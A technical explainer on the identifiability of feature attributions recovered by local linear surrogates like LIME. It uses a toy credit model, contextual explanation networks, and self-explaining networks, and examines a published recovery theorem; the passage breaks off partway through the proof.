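# Identifiability of feature attributions recovered by local linear surrogate models

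## What does it mean to recover a model's local explanation from its predictions?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that describes how much each input of a predictive model contributed to a single prediction. A bank might need one to explain to an applicant why its model turned down a loan. If the model is too complex to read directly, an analyst can fit a linear model to its predictions for similar applicants and report the coefficients as the attribution. This linear model is called a local linear surrogate. It is local because it only has to match the complex model for applicants similar to this one, and a surrogate because it stands in for the complex model.

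Fitting a surrogate always produces coefficients, but they may not match the weights that the complex model applies, and a user who sees only predictions cannot inspect the model to check. This matters because different attribution methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order). They argue that every method rests on assumptions that users rarely see.

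### A credit model with regional weights

For example, a small credit model might score applicants on income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, with weights that depend on c, the share of residents in the applicant's district who live in a city. The score is (0.5 + 0.5c) × income + (−1 + 0.5c) × debt.

An applicant from a wholly rural district (c = 0) who earns 40,000 and owes 10,000 scores 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. The score is the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of approval, so a score of 1 means a 73% probability. In a wholly urban district, the same applicant would score 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, which means a 97% probability.

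The weights 0.5 and −1 are the local coefficients for the rural applicant. An analyst who has never seen the formula, but can submit invented applications and read the answers, would have to recover 0.5 and −1 from those answers.

### The LIME procedure

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known procedure of this kind. LIME has five steps.

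1. Draw perturbed inputs around the explained point, which is the input whose prediction is in question.
2. Query the model at each perturbed input and record the prediction.
3. Give each perturbed input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the explained point.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded predictions by weighted least squares.
5. Read the fitted coefficients as the attribution.

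With an intercept included, the fourth step chooses the numbers b and θ that minimise

Σ_k π(x_k) · [ f(x_k) − b − θ·x_k ]² + Ω(θ), where π(x_k) = exp( −D(x0, x_k)² / σ² ).

x0 is the explained point, x_k is the k-th perturbed input, and f(x_k) is the model's prediction for it. The surrogate predicts b + θ·x_k, where b is the intercept and θ is the vector of coefficients, one per feature. D measures distance, and the width σ sets how fast the weight π falls with distance. With σ = 1, an input one unit away has weight 0.37 and an input two units away has weight 0.02. The last term, Ω(θ), penalises complicated explanations, for instance by ruling out any with more than ten non-zero coefficients. The recovered coefficients, written θ̂, are the value of θ at the minimum.

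In the original version, the surrogate takes strings of zeros and ones as input. For a text, each digit marks whether a word is kept or removed; for an image, it marks whether a patch of similar pixels keeps its colours or turns grey. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a fixed number of features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, then refit the surrogate on those features by least squares. They report that 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

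In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, which supports LIME's explanation. Such independent support is often missing. They also note that the chosen features cannot express some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, greying out patches one by one cannot reveal why.

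The procedure has changed little in ten years. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), a method for models of geographical data, minimises the same weighted squared error for two kinds of perturbation. One set of coefficients describes the effect of keeping a feature rather than replacing it with a median value, and the other describes the effect of relocation. The method sensibly does not add the two sets together, because a coefficient has meaning only relative to the perturbations used to estimate it.

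The procedure recovers the credit model's local coefficients exactly if the analyst keeps the region fixed and uses log-odds. The rural applicant's log-odds are 1. Raising income by one unit gives 1.5, and raising debt by one unit instead gives 0. The differences, 0.5 and −1, are the local coefficients, so three queries are enough to determine the intercept and both coefficients. The distance weights do not affect the result because a linear function fits every sample without error.

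Both provisos matter. If the query with the higher income also comes from a slightly more urban district, with c = 0.2, the score is 0.6 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1. The score then rises by 1.1, more than twice the true weight on income, because the query changed the weights along with the feature. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of models whose parameters depend on context, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write the surrogate's objective over a neighbourhood of features and context together. They advise stating the context in which an explanation holds.

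Ribeiro and colleagues fit their surrogates to probabilities. On that scale the three predictions are 0.731, 0.818 and 0.5, with differences of 0.087 and −0.231. The signs are unchanged, but debt now seems to matter 2.7 times as much as income, although its weight in the model is only twice as large.

### Three targets for a coefficient

Recovered coefficients can be right or wrong only relative to a reference, and there are three natural candidates: the coefficients the model uses, the gradient of its output (its rate of change when one input moves very slightly), and the best linear fit over a neighbourhood. These can differ even in a model with a single feature, though people often treat them as the same.

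Let the model multiply income x by a weight that itself depends on income, namely x². Its output is x³. For an applicant with x = 1 the weight in use is 1. The gradient is 3x² = 3, since a small rise in income also raises the weight on income. For the best linear fit, let the perturbed incomes spread evenly from 0 to 2 and write x = 1 + u, so that u runs from −1 to 1 and the output is 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The least-squares slope is the average of u times the output, divided by the average of u². The constant and the u² term average out by symmetry, which leaves

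slope = 3 + (average of u⁴) / (average of u²) = 3 + (1/5)/(1/3) = 3.6.

If the neighbourhood has radius r instead of 1, the surrogate's slope is 3 + 0.6r². As the neighbourhood shrinks, the slope approaches the gradient, which is 3, not the coefficient in use, which is 1.

Each of the three numbers correctly answers a different question. An applicant who wants to know what a small pay rise would do needs the gradient, while an auditor who wants to know what weight the model placed on income needs the coefficient in use. The best linear fit summarises the model over a range of incomes and changes with that range. In the credit model, all three are equal on the log-odds scale with the region fixed, because the score is then exactly linear in income and debt. Even for a linear model, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves only that LIME's coefficients are proportional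 to the gradient, not that they are equal to it.

People most often confuse the targets when they interpret goodness of fit. The usual measure is the local R², the share of the variation in the model's nearby predictions that the surrogate reproduces. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, takes a high local R² as a sign that the LIME coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. That is fair if the target is the best linear fit, but a high R² is not evidence about the weights inside the model. In the example above, the surrogate's slope of 3.6 comes with an R² of 0.84. Different sets of coefficients may also fit about equally well. In the experiments of *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), changing how the surrogate's samples were drawn altered the coefficients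 and the ranking of features without a comparable change in accuracy on held-out points.

### Models that carry their own coefficients

We can test whether a surrogate finds the coefficients a model uses only if the model has coefficients that we can read, and most complex models don't. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, observe that a "true" influence to compare against is rarely available, and that researchers usually use a proxy instead, removing a feature and measuring how far the prediction drops. A few families of models do have readable coefficients, because they predict by generating coefficients and then applying them.

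The oldest of these comes from statistics, where Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models in 1993. These are linear regressions whose coefficients are smooth functions of other variables, which they called effect modifiers. The credit model is a varying-coefficient model with the urban share as its effect modifier. Hastie and Tibshirani originally wanted to make linear regression more flexible, and they concentrated on simple cases such as coefficients that drift over time.

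Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, kept the linear part and replaced the smooth function with a neural network. A contextual explanation network (CEN) takes two inputs. The context c may be something as unwieldy as a photograph or a page of text. The features x are variables that a person can interpret. A context encoder φ turns the context into coefficients, and the model applies them to the features:

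log-odds of the prediction = f(x, c) = xᵀφ(c) = φ₁(c)x₁ + … + φ_d(c)x_d,

where d is the number of features, and one of the features can be a constant 1 to provide an intercept. In the general version the encoder outputs a probability distribution over coefficients. In the deterministic version, the one that matters for recovery, it outputs a single vector θ* = φ(c), and anyone with access to the network can read the true local coefficients after one pass through the encoder. To keep them from varying wildly, the encoder can build them as a weighted average of a small dictionary of learned coefficient vectors.

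The made-up credit model has a fairly close real counterpart. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained a network of the same kind to classify household clusters in Uganda as poor or not poor, with satellite images as the context and 65 survey variables as the features. The dictionary held 16 coefficient vectors, but the encoder mostly picked one of two. It tended to choose the first for urban areas and the second for rural ones. The two vectors put quite different weights on the reliability of the water source and on the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. The network reached 81.5% accuracy, against 75.7% for a logistic regression on the survey variables alone and 62.5% for one on the image data alone.

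Self-explaining networks, designed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, drop the separate context and use one input in both roles, so f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. By the product rule, the gradient is then θ(x) plus a term for the change in θ, as in the x³ example, where that term added 2 to the coefficient of 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without a constraint the model is no more interpretable than any deep network, so during training they penalize the gap between the gradient and θ(x), which pushes two of the three targets together. A CEN doesn't need this penalty because, with the context fixed, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the features is φ(c) by construction.

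In a companion paper, *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) point out that a model explained by LIME never used LIME's explanations to make its predictions, whereas a CEN predicts by applying its own. We can therefore test a surrogate by fitting it to a CEN's predictions with φ(c) hidden, then comparing the result with φ(c). Al-Shedivat and colleagues proved that the surrogate recovers φ(c) under certain conditions. One condition is that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. In the credit model L is about 0.71, so two districts whose urban shares differ by 0.1 have coefficient vectors at most about 0.071 apart.

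### Identifiability and estimation error

Recovery can fail because the coefficients are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited predictions of the kind available would not determine them uniquely. It can also fail when the coefficients are identifiable but the analyst has too few predictions to estimate them precisely. The resulting gap between the estimated and true coefficients is estimation error. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) lists over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, and the sense used here is the basic one, point identification.

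Suppose the bank's test system accepts only applications in which debt equals income. For rural applicants with income and debt of t units each, the credit model's log-odds are then 0.5t − 1t = −0.5t. Weights of 0.5 on income and −1 on debt reproduce this, but so do 0 and −0.5, or 2 and −2.5. More queries would not help, because debt would equal income in all of them.

The second-moment matrix reveals this kind of failure. If a_k is the feature vector of the k-th sample, the matrix M is the average of a_k a_kᵀ over the samples, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how well the samples cover their least-covered direction. For the samples (1, 1) and (2, 2), that eigenvalue is 0. Adding one applicant with no debt, (1, 0), raises it to 0.16, and the predictions then determine both weights.

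Estimation error here comes from the choice of perturbed inputs rather than from noisy measurements, as in ordinary statistics, because a deterministic model returns the same output for the same input every time. In the x³ model, two samples at 0.5 and 1.5 give a slope of 3.25, while two at 0 and 2 give a slope of 4. As the number of evenly spread samples grows, the slope settles at 3.6. The same effect appeared in the energy study, where LIME explanations for fault detection hardly changed from run to run, while those for a neural network predicting energy use varied more near the boundaries between building types.

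More samples reduce only that kind of error. They bring the surrogate's coefficient to 3.6, while the model uses a coefficient of 1, because the surrogate estimates a different quantity. The model's coefficient is still identifiable if the user knows that the model has the form θ(x)·x, with one feature and no intercept. Dividing a single prediction by x then gives the coefficient exactly. This doesn't work with two features, since each prediction gives one equation for two unknown weights. Yao and colleagues call estimating separate parameters from a single observation ill-posed unless further structure, such as smoothness or sparsity, links the parameters of different observations.

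## Do a model's predictions fix its local coefficients at all?

If a user can query a model without limit and every answer is exact, there is no estimation error, and recovery can fail only if different coefficients produce the same predictions. Whether that can happen depends mainly on whether the user can change the features without changing the context.

### Exact recovery with the context held fixed

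In a contextual explanation network, the coefficients depend only on the context. If every query uses c0, the context being explained, every prediction uses the same coefficient vector θ* = φ(c0). A query with features x_k and log-odds s_k then gives one linear equation, x_kᵀθ* = s_k. With d features, θ* has d unknown entries, so d queries with linearly independent feature vectors determine it exactly.

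In the credit model, take a district with an urban share of 0.4 and call the unknown weights a (income) and b (debt). An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 has log-odds of 2, and one with income 2 and debt 3 has log-odds of −1:

4a + b = 2
2a + 3b = −1.

Substituting b = 2 − 4a into the lower equation gives 6 − 10a = −1, so a = 0.7 and b = −0.8, which are the model's weights for that district.

The two applicants are very different, but this doesn't matter because the log-odds are linear over the whole feature space for a fixed context. The user therefore doesn't need to keep the queries within a small neighbourhood. The encoder doesn't have to be smooth either. The weights could jump sharply at an urban share of 0.41 and the two equations would still hold, because both queries use the same district.

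If the intercept is also unknown, the user needs d + 1 affinely independent queries. With two features, that means three applicants whose points do not lie on a line. A third applicant with income 3 and debt 2 would add no information, because that point is midway between the other two and its log-odds must be 0.5 whatever the intercept is. An applicant with no income and no debt would work, because the log-odds there equal the intercept.

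Statisticians write the same requirement as a rank condition. *Varying Random Coefficient Models* (2018) requires the average of xxᵀ over cases that share a context to have full rank. Without further assumptions, this condition rules out models in which the context contains every feature. The context can also contain only some of the features. If the credit model's weights depended on debt as well as on the urban share, fixing the context would also fix debt. Varying income would still reveal the weight on income, but the debt term would be a constant that nobody could separate from an intercept.

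In Al-Shedivat and colleagues' model of poverty in Uganda, a user can change the survey answers and keep the satellite image the same. But in most work on explaining existing models, the features are derived from the input, so changing a feature also changes the context.

### Different coefficients, identical predictions

In a self-explaining network, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, each query at a new input gives one equation with d new unknowns, the coefficients at that input. If v(x)ᵀx = 0 at every x, then θ(x) + v(x) gives the same predictions as θ(x).

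Compare a model with constant coefficients (3, 1) and a model with coefficients (3 + x₂, 1 − x₁). The prediction of the varying model is

(3 + x₂)x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ = 3x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂ − x₁x₂ = 3x₁ + x₂,

which is also the prediction of the constant one. At x = (2, 4) both predict 10, but the coefficients are (3, 1) in one model and (7, −1) in the other, so the two do not even agree on whether the second feature counts for or against. A user who knew the prediction at every possible input could not tell which model produced it.

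Requiring the coefficients to vary smoothly with the input does not make them unique. The added term (x₂, −x₁) is the input rotated by 90 degrees, so the coefficients move exactly as far as the input does, and their Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling the term by 0.1 gives the coefficients (3 + 0.1x₂, 1 − 0.1x₁), which have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 and still predict 3x₁ + x₂. At (2, 4) they are (3.4, 0.8). A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant brings the alternatives closer to (3, 1), but any bound above zero still allows some alternatives.

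With more features, the coefficients can change in more ways without changing the predictions. If the entries of a matrix A satisfy A_ij = −A_ji, then Ax is orthogonal to x, so adding Ax to the coefficients leaves the predictions the same. Such a matrix has one free entry for each pair of features, so ten features give 45 free numbers, before counting any non-linear additions. *Semiparametric Estimation of Correlated Random Coefficient Models without Instrumental Variables* (2019) describes the same change pair by pair: adding a multiple of x_j to the weight on x_l and subtracting the same multiple of x_l from the weight on x_j leaves the model unchanged. This moves an interaction from one weight to the other. The product x₁x₂ can count as a weight of x₂ on the first feature, a weight of x₁ on the second, or any mixture of the two, and longer products such as x₁x₂x₃ can be reassigned in the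 same way.

### What happens in fitted models

The people who build these models know about the problem but disagree about how much it matters. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, use a neural network to generate one coefficient per feature for tabular data. They warn that a weight of x₂/x₁ on the first feature would contribute x₂ to the prediction, but report that this did not happen in their tests. In one test, they simulated 100,000 cases with eight features, using a true function that included the first feature only as ½x₁ and omitted the last two. The fitted weights stayed close to ½ for the first feature and close to zero for the last two.

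A network trained by gradient descent would probably struggle to learn the weight x₂/x₁, because it grows without bound near x₁ = 0. The weights (3 + x₂, 1 − x₁) have no such spike, so this difficulty doesn't rule them out.

Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024), in *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, replaced the network with sums of small decision trees and fitted the same simulated data. They state that nothing can guarantee identifiability when the context and the features are the same variables, but they too found weights close to the ones they expected. The fitting procedure helped determine these weights. The true function contains the term ⅛x₅²x₆, and the trees put all of it into the weight on x₆, although a weight of ⅛x₅x₆ on x₅ would have predicted just as well.

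Zakrisson and Lindholm compared the two methods on real data, using 678,008 French motor insurance policies. The two models' test losses differed by less than half a percent, but the models disagreed about the area code. The LocalGLMnet analysis had suggested dropping it, while in the tree model it had the second-largest average weight among the features that could be compared. Area code is highly correlated with population density, so collinearity may be part of the explanation. Zakrisson and Lindholm suspect that many very different sets of coefficients give similar predictions here, but they could not check because they did not have LocalGLMnet's individual predictions.

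Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*. They study networks that generate an intercept as well as the weights, and call these networks "severely underdetermined". For the target x₁ + 3x₂, a network can output the weights (7, 0) instead of (1, 3) at the point (2, 4), since both give 14. They blame the L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which the original design used to encourage zeros.

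They are right about the penalty, but their example doesn't quite show it. The penalty is 7 for the weights (7, 0) and only 4 for the true weights. Among weights that give the exact prediction, (0, 3.5) has the lowest penalty, 3.5. In general the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the input with the largest absolute value, and the intercept counts as an input that always equals 1. This explains their result in an experiment with the target 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. At their test point, x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333, so the constant 1 is the largest input. The network produced an intercept of 0.593 and weights of −0.005 and 0.009, so nearly the whole prediction came from the intercept. The network still predicted very well, with a mean squared error of 0.0115 on test data against a noise floor of 0.01.

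### Constraints that restore uniqueness

Predictions do not determine a unique set of coefficients, so further constraints are needed. In *Flexible generalized varying coefficient regression models*, Lee, Mammen and Park (2012) require each coefficient to be a sum of functions of single features, excluding the feature it multiplies. This restriction alone does not make the coefficients unique, as they show with essentially the counterexample above. They therefore also require each function, and its product with its own argument, to average to zero. The constant and linear parts that these conditions remove go into separate terms, α_j x_j for single features and α_jk x_j x_k for pairs.

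For the coefficients (3 + x₂, 1 − x₁), the constants contribute 3x₁ + x₂ and the linear parts contribute x₁x₂ − x₁x₂ = 0, so the total is the same as for the constant coefficients (3, 1). An interaction is now assigned to the pair of features rather than to either one, which seems the most accurate way to attribute it. However, weights that depend on two features jointly, such as x₂x₃, are no longer allowed. The features must also vary enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue above zero.

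Other designs need other constraints. *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2019) uses a sum of functions, each applied to a weighted combination of features, and allows at most one of these functions to be linear. With more than one linear function, x₁ could also be written as (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2. *LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) combines a linear model with a network correction that can absorb or cancel the linear weights. Capping the correction's Lipschitz constant reduces this problem. To get full identifiability, the method also finds the part of the trained correction that is a linear function of the training features and moves it into the linear weights.

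Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, avoid a free coefficient network. For each new case, their method fits a linear correction to similar training cases, adds it to a linear model shared by the whole data set, and predicts with the sum. The fits include a penalty on squared coefficients, so each has exactly one best set of weights, even when features are collinear. Rerunning the procedure therefore gives the same coefficients every time, but the predictions alone still don't determine them, because the coefficients change with the input. Eisenberg and colleagues also note that the coefficients do not show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases.

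### The gradient penalty as a choice

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalize the length of ∇f(x) − θ(x), which is another way to choose among coefficients that give the same predictions. They start from a model with constant coefficients, where the gradient of f is θ. If the network uses learned concepts h(x) instead of raw features, the chain rule multiplies θ(x) in the penalty by the derivatives of h.

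Predictions determine the gradient, so the penalty can rank sets of coefficients that give the same predictions. For example, the gradient of 3x₁ + x₂ is (3, 1) everywhere. The constant coefficients (3, 1) match this gradient, so their penalty is zero. The coefficients (3 + x₂, 1 − x₁) give the same predictions, but their penalty is the length of x, which is about 4.5 at the point (2, 4).

With raw features and no intercept, few functions can meet the penalty exactly. The coefficients would have to satisfy both θ(x) = ∇f(x) and θ(x)ᵀx = f(x), and together these require

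x·∇f(x) = f(x).

The condition x·∇f(x) = f(x) holds everywhere only if f is homogeneous of degree one, by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. This means that f(tx) = t f(x) for every positive t, so doubling every feature doubles the prediction. To prove this, we differentiate f(tx)/t with respect to t, which gives [tx·∇f(tx) − f(tx)]/t². The numerator is zero by the condition applied at tx, so the ratio is constant and equals its value at t = 1, which is f(x).

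The function x₁x₂ fails this test, since doubling both features quadruples it. Using its gradient, (x₂, x₁), as coefficients would predict 2x₁x₂, twice the correct value. For a given f, the gap between θ(x) and ∇f(x) is at least |f(x) − x·∇f(x)| divided by the length of x, which for x₁x₂ at (2, 4) is 8/4.47, or about 1.8. Training can reduce the gap below this bound only by changing the predictions. In practice, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the penalty on this gap a finite weight, so training balances the gap against prediction error.

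ReLU networks without bias terms do pass. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and replaces negative values with zero, and scaling the input to either step by a positive t scales its output by t. These networks are also piecewise linear, so a surrogate that stays within one piece can recover the gradient exactly. They can be nonlinear only because they have a kink at zero. If f is homogeneous of degree one and has a gradient at zero, then f(tx)/t equals f(x) for every positive t and approaches ∇f(0)·x as t shrinks to zero, so f is linear. A self-explaining network that is smooth everywhere and meets the penalty exactly is therefore a linear regression.

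Hammer and colleagues remove the restriction by letting the intercept vary with the input and leaving it out of the gradient penalty. The intercept can then equal f(x) − x·∇f(x), so any differentiable function can satisfy the penalty. For their target 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the weights become 1 + x₂ and 1 + x₁, and the intercept becomes 1 − x₁x₂.

They require the weights generated at one point to also predict the network's output at points partway towards similar training cases. They do not train on the exact gradient because it is noisy and takes a lot of computation. In the experiment where the intercept had taken over, the added requirement gave weights of 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true derivatives of 0.667 and 0.905, and the test error hardly changed (0.0118).

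On a benchmark's step-like targets, the new penalty reduced the squared error in the explained local changes from 3.95 to 0.13. Training minimises nearly the same quantity, so some improvement was to be expected. On the benchmark's smooth non-linear targets, the correlation with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, was about zero with or without the penalty.

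### Ambiguities that remain at a fixed context

Holding the context fixed removes the orthogonal-term problem, but the user also needs varied queries and informative outputs. For example, when the test system accepted only applications with debt equal to income, many pairs of weights fit the rural applicants perfectly.

The predictions fix only the component of θ* that lies in the span of the queried feature vectors, here the direction (1, 1). Software that solves least squares with the pseudo-inverse returns that component because it is the shortest vector that fits the predictions. In this case it returns (−0.25, −0.25), which gives income a negative weight although its weight in the model is 0.5.

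Testing accuracy on similar applications would not reveal this problem, because all the solutions predict equally well there. *Identifiability in penalized function-on-function regression models* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for regressions whose inputs are whole curves, and rules out cross-validation and bootstrapping as ways to detect the problem. A user can detect it from the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix, because that eigenvalue depends only on the queries. Choosing better queries sometimes fixes the problem, but not if the features are tied by definition, as total debt is to card debt and mortgage debt.

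Models with several classes bring an ambiguity of their own. Al-Shedivat and colleagues, like Hammer and colleagues, turn one score per class into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. Adding the same vector u to every class's weights raises every score by u·x, and the division cancels the change. Suppose a bank can approve, refer or refuse an application, with these weights on income and debt:

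| Decision | Original weights | After subtracting (0.7, −0.8) from each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | (0.7, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Refer | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.5, 0.7) |
| Refuse | (0, 0) | (−0.7, 0.8) |

Both versions give every applicant the same probabilities, yet someone who reads the last column row by row would conclude that income and debt are irrelevant to approval. The probabilities determine only the differences between the classes' weights. Hammer and colleagues read each class's weights as a separate regression, which is safe only after fixing a convention, such as setting one class's weights to zero.

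If the model returns only a decision, the user also loses the scale of the weights. Weights of (0.7, −0.8) and (7, −8) produce the same decision for every applicant. With enough queries on both sides of the boundary, the user can locate it, for example at a debt of 3.5 for an income of 4, and recover the direction of the weight vector but not its length. The applicant with income 4 and debt 1 is about 1.9 units from the boundary, so all labels within a radius of 1.5 are approvals, and a surrogate fitted to them would return weights of zero.

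Probabilities keep all the information in the log-odds but change the scale. The slope of a probability p with respect to a feature is p(1 − p) times the feature's coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 appears as 0.5 when p = 0.5 and as 0.095 when p = 0.95. Someone comparing two applicants with these probabilities might conclude that the feature matters five times as much for one as for the other, although the model gives it the same weight for both. Converting each probability to log-odds before fitting removes the distortion if the system reports enough digits. With only two decimal places, log-odds of 6 and 7 both give a probability of 1.00.

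## What does the recovery theorem for contextual explanation networks prove?

If a user can hold the context fixed, d suitable queries recover d coefficients exactly. But the context often changes with the features. A bank's auditor might have only real applications to submit, each from a different district, or the features might come from the same photograph as the context. Each prediction then uses slightly different coefficients, and the surrogate has to recover the coefficients for the point being explained.

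In Theorem 6 of *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that, for this case, the surrogate recovers the network's own coefficients. This is true if the sampled contexts are close to the explained one and the features vary enough, but the published proof does not establish it. A shorter argument proves it and also bounds the error.

### The theorem

The model's log-odds are xᵀφ(c), and the coefficients to recover are θ* = φ(c0). The user draws K samples (x_k, c_k) from a sampling distribution and chooses θ̂ to minimise

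(1/K) Σ_k [ x_kᵀφ(c_k) − x_kᵀθ ]².

The user sees the log-odds x_kᵀφ(c_k) of each prediction, but not the coefficients φ(c_k). There are two further conditions. The encoder must have a Lipschitz constant L, and the sampling distribution must concentrate around the explained point, in the sense that

P( ‖(x_k, c_k) − (x0, c0)‖ > t ) < ε(t), where ε(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

The theorem's conclusion is that

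P( ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ > t ) ≤ δ(t), where δ(t) → 0 as t → ∞,

for some function δ that depends on K and L. Al-Shedivat and colleagues read this as a guarantee that sampling close to the explained point recovers θ* with high probability.

The loss differs slightly from LIME's. It has no distance weights, because the sampling distribution already determines how close the samples are. It also compares log-odds instead of probabilities and doesn't penalize complicated explanations.

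### What the assumptions do

The model and the surrogate must both be linear in the same features. If the surrogate lacks one of them, the remaining coefficients absorb its effect. Suppose an analyst samples rural applicants whose debt is always half their income, and fits a surrogate on income alone. The model's log-odds are then 0.5 × income − 1 × (income/2) = 0, so the surrogate gives income a weight of zero.

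The encoder must be deterministic. If it outputs a probability distribution over coefficients instead, the model averages the resulting predictions. Suppose that for some district the encoder assigns probability ½ to the rural weights (0.5, −1) and ½ to the urban weights (1, −0.5). For an applicant without debt, the averaged probability of approval is 0.5 at an income of 0, 0.931 at an income of 4 and 0.991 at an income of 8. The corresponding log-odds are 0, 2.61 and 4.68. They rise less over the second four units of income than over the first, so they are not linear in income and there is no single θ* to recover. For such models, Al-Shedivat and colleagues interpret a prediction through the distribution of coefficients given that prediction.

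The dictionary encoder, which the Uganda model uses, avoids this problem because it averages the coefficient vectors before applying them. With equal weights on the rural and urban vectors, it would use (0.75, −0.75), and every four units of income would add 3.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the coefficients can differ between the sampled contexts and the explained one. It is about 0.71 in the credit model, but much larger in a network that switches abruptly between coefficient vectors. If two vectors are one unit apart and the encoder moves from one to the other over a context distance of 0.01, L is at least 100. The Uganda model might switch abruptly in some regions, since its encoder mostly picked one of two vectors.

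The theorem assumes a loss with no penalty. With a fixed penalty, sampling closer can make recovery worse. Suppose the user fixes the context and adds a penalty of 0.1 × ‖θ‖² to the loss. If the features are uncorrelated and each has an average square of m, the solution is θ̂ = θ* × m/(m + 0.1). With m = 1, the surrogate returns 91% of each coefficient. If the user samples closer, so that every feature value is ten times smaller, m falls to 0.01 and the surrogate returns only 9%. Al-Shedivat and colleagues note that existing statistical theory could extend their analysis to penalties and other convex losses, but they do not do this.

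They also prove only the two-class case. In a footnote, they state that several classes reduce to it by comparing each class with all the others together. This reduction fails for the softmax function. For the bank that can approve, refer or refuse, the log-odds of approval against the other two decisions together are

0.7 × income − 0.8 × debt − ln( exp(0.2 × income − 0.1 × debt) + 1 ).

With no debt, they rise by 2.32 as income goes from 0 to 4 and by 2.19 as it goes from 4 to 8. The theorem's setting does apply when comparing any two classes at a time. For example, the logarithm of the ratio of the approval probability to the referral probability is exactly 0.5 × income − 0.7 × debt.

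### The published proof

The proof first replaces each x_k with a feature vector a_k = a(x_k − x0), where a is a function with Lipschitz constant C. The effect of the shift by x0 depends on how the features are centred. Apart from this shift, readers can think of a_k as the vector of feature values, with C = 1.

Because the encoder is deterministic, the k-th log-odds are a_kᵀφ(c_k), and fitting the surrogate is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

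θ̂ = M⁺ · (1/K) Σ_k a_k a_kᵀ φ(c_k),

where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of a_k a_kᵀ, and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. If M is invertible, M⁺ is the ordinary inverse M⁻¹. We can then write θ* as M⁻¹Mθ* and subtract it from both sides:

θ̂ − θ* = (1/K) Σ_k M⁻¹ a_k a_kᵀ [ φ(c_k) − φ(c0) ].

This equation, the core of the proof, expresses the error as a matrix-weighted average of the differences between the sampled coefficients and the true ones. If every sample has the context c0, all the differences are zero and recovery is exact.

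With a single feature, the surrogate averages the model's weights in proportion to the square of the feature. For example, suppose two applicants have no debt. The first has an income of 1 and lives in a rural district (c = 0), and the second has an income of 3 and lives in a district with c = 0.2. The model's weight on income is 0.5 for the first applicant and 0.6 for the second. The second applicant counts nine times as much as the first, so the surrogate returns (0.5 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.59, which is 0.09 too high for the rural applicant.

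Next, Al-Shedivat and colleagues bound the size of this average. Each difference φ(c_k) − φ(c0) has length at most L‖c_k − c0‖, and multiplying by M⁻¹ stretches a vector by at most 1/λ_min(M), where λ_min(M) is the smallest eigenvalue of M. They arrive at

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ CL/λ_min(M) · (1/K) Σ_k ‖x_k − x0‖ ‖c_k − c0‖.

They then choose a cutoff τ for the distances and write ε_x(τ) and ε_c(τ) for the probabilities that a sample's features or context lie beyond it. The probability of an error above t is then, in their version, at most

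P( λ_min(M/(Cτ)²) < L/(C²t) ) + ε_x(τ) + ε_c(τ).

The remaining task is to show that λ_min(M) is unlikely to be small. For this they use a matrix Chernoff bound. Tropp (2010), in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices*, showed that a sum of independent random matrices is unlikely to have a smallest eigenvalue far below that of its expected value, provided that the matrices have no negative eigenvalues and a common upper limit on their largest ones. In the form that Al-Shedivat and colleagues use, the bound is

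P( λ_min(M/(Cτ)²) < α ) ≤ d · exp( −K · D(α‖μ) ), for α between 0 and μ.

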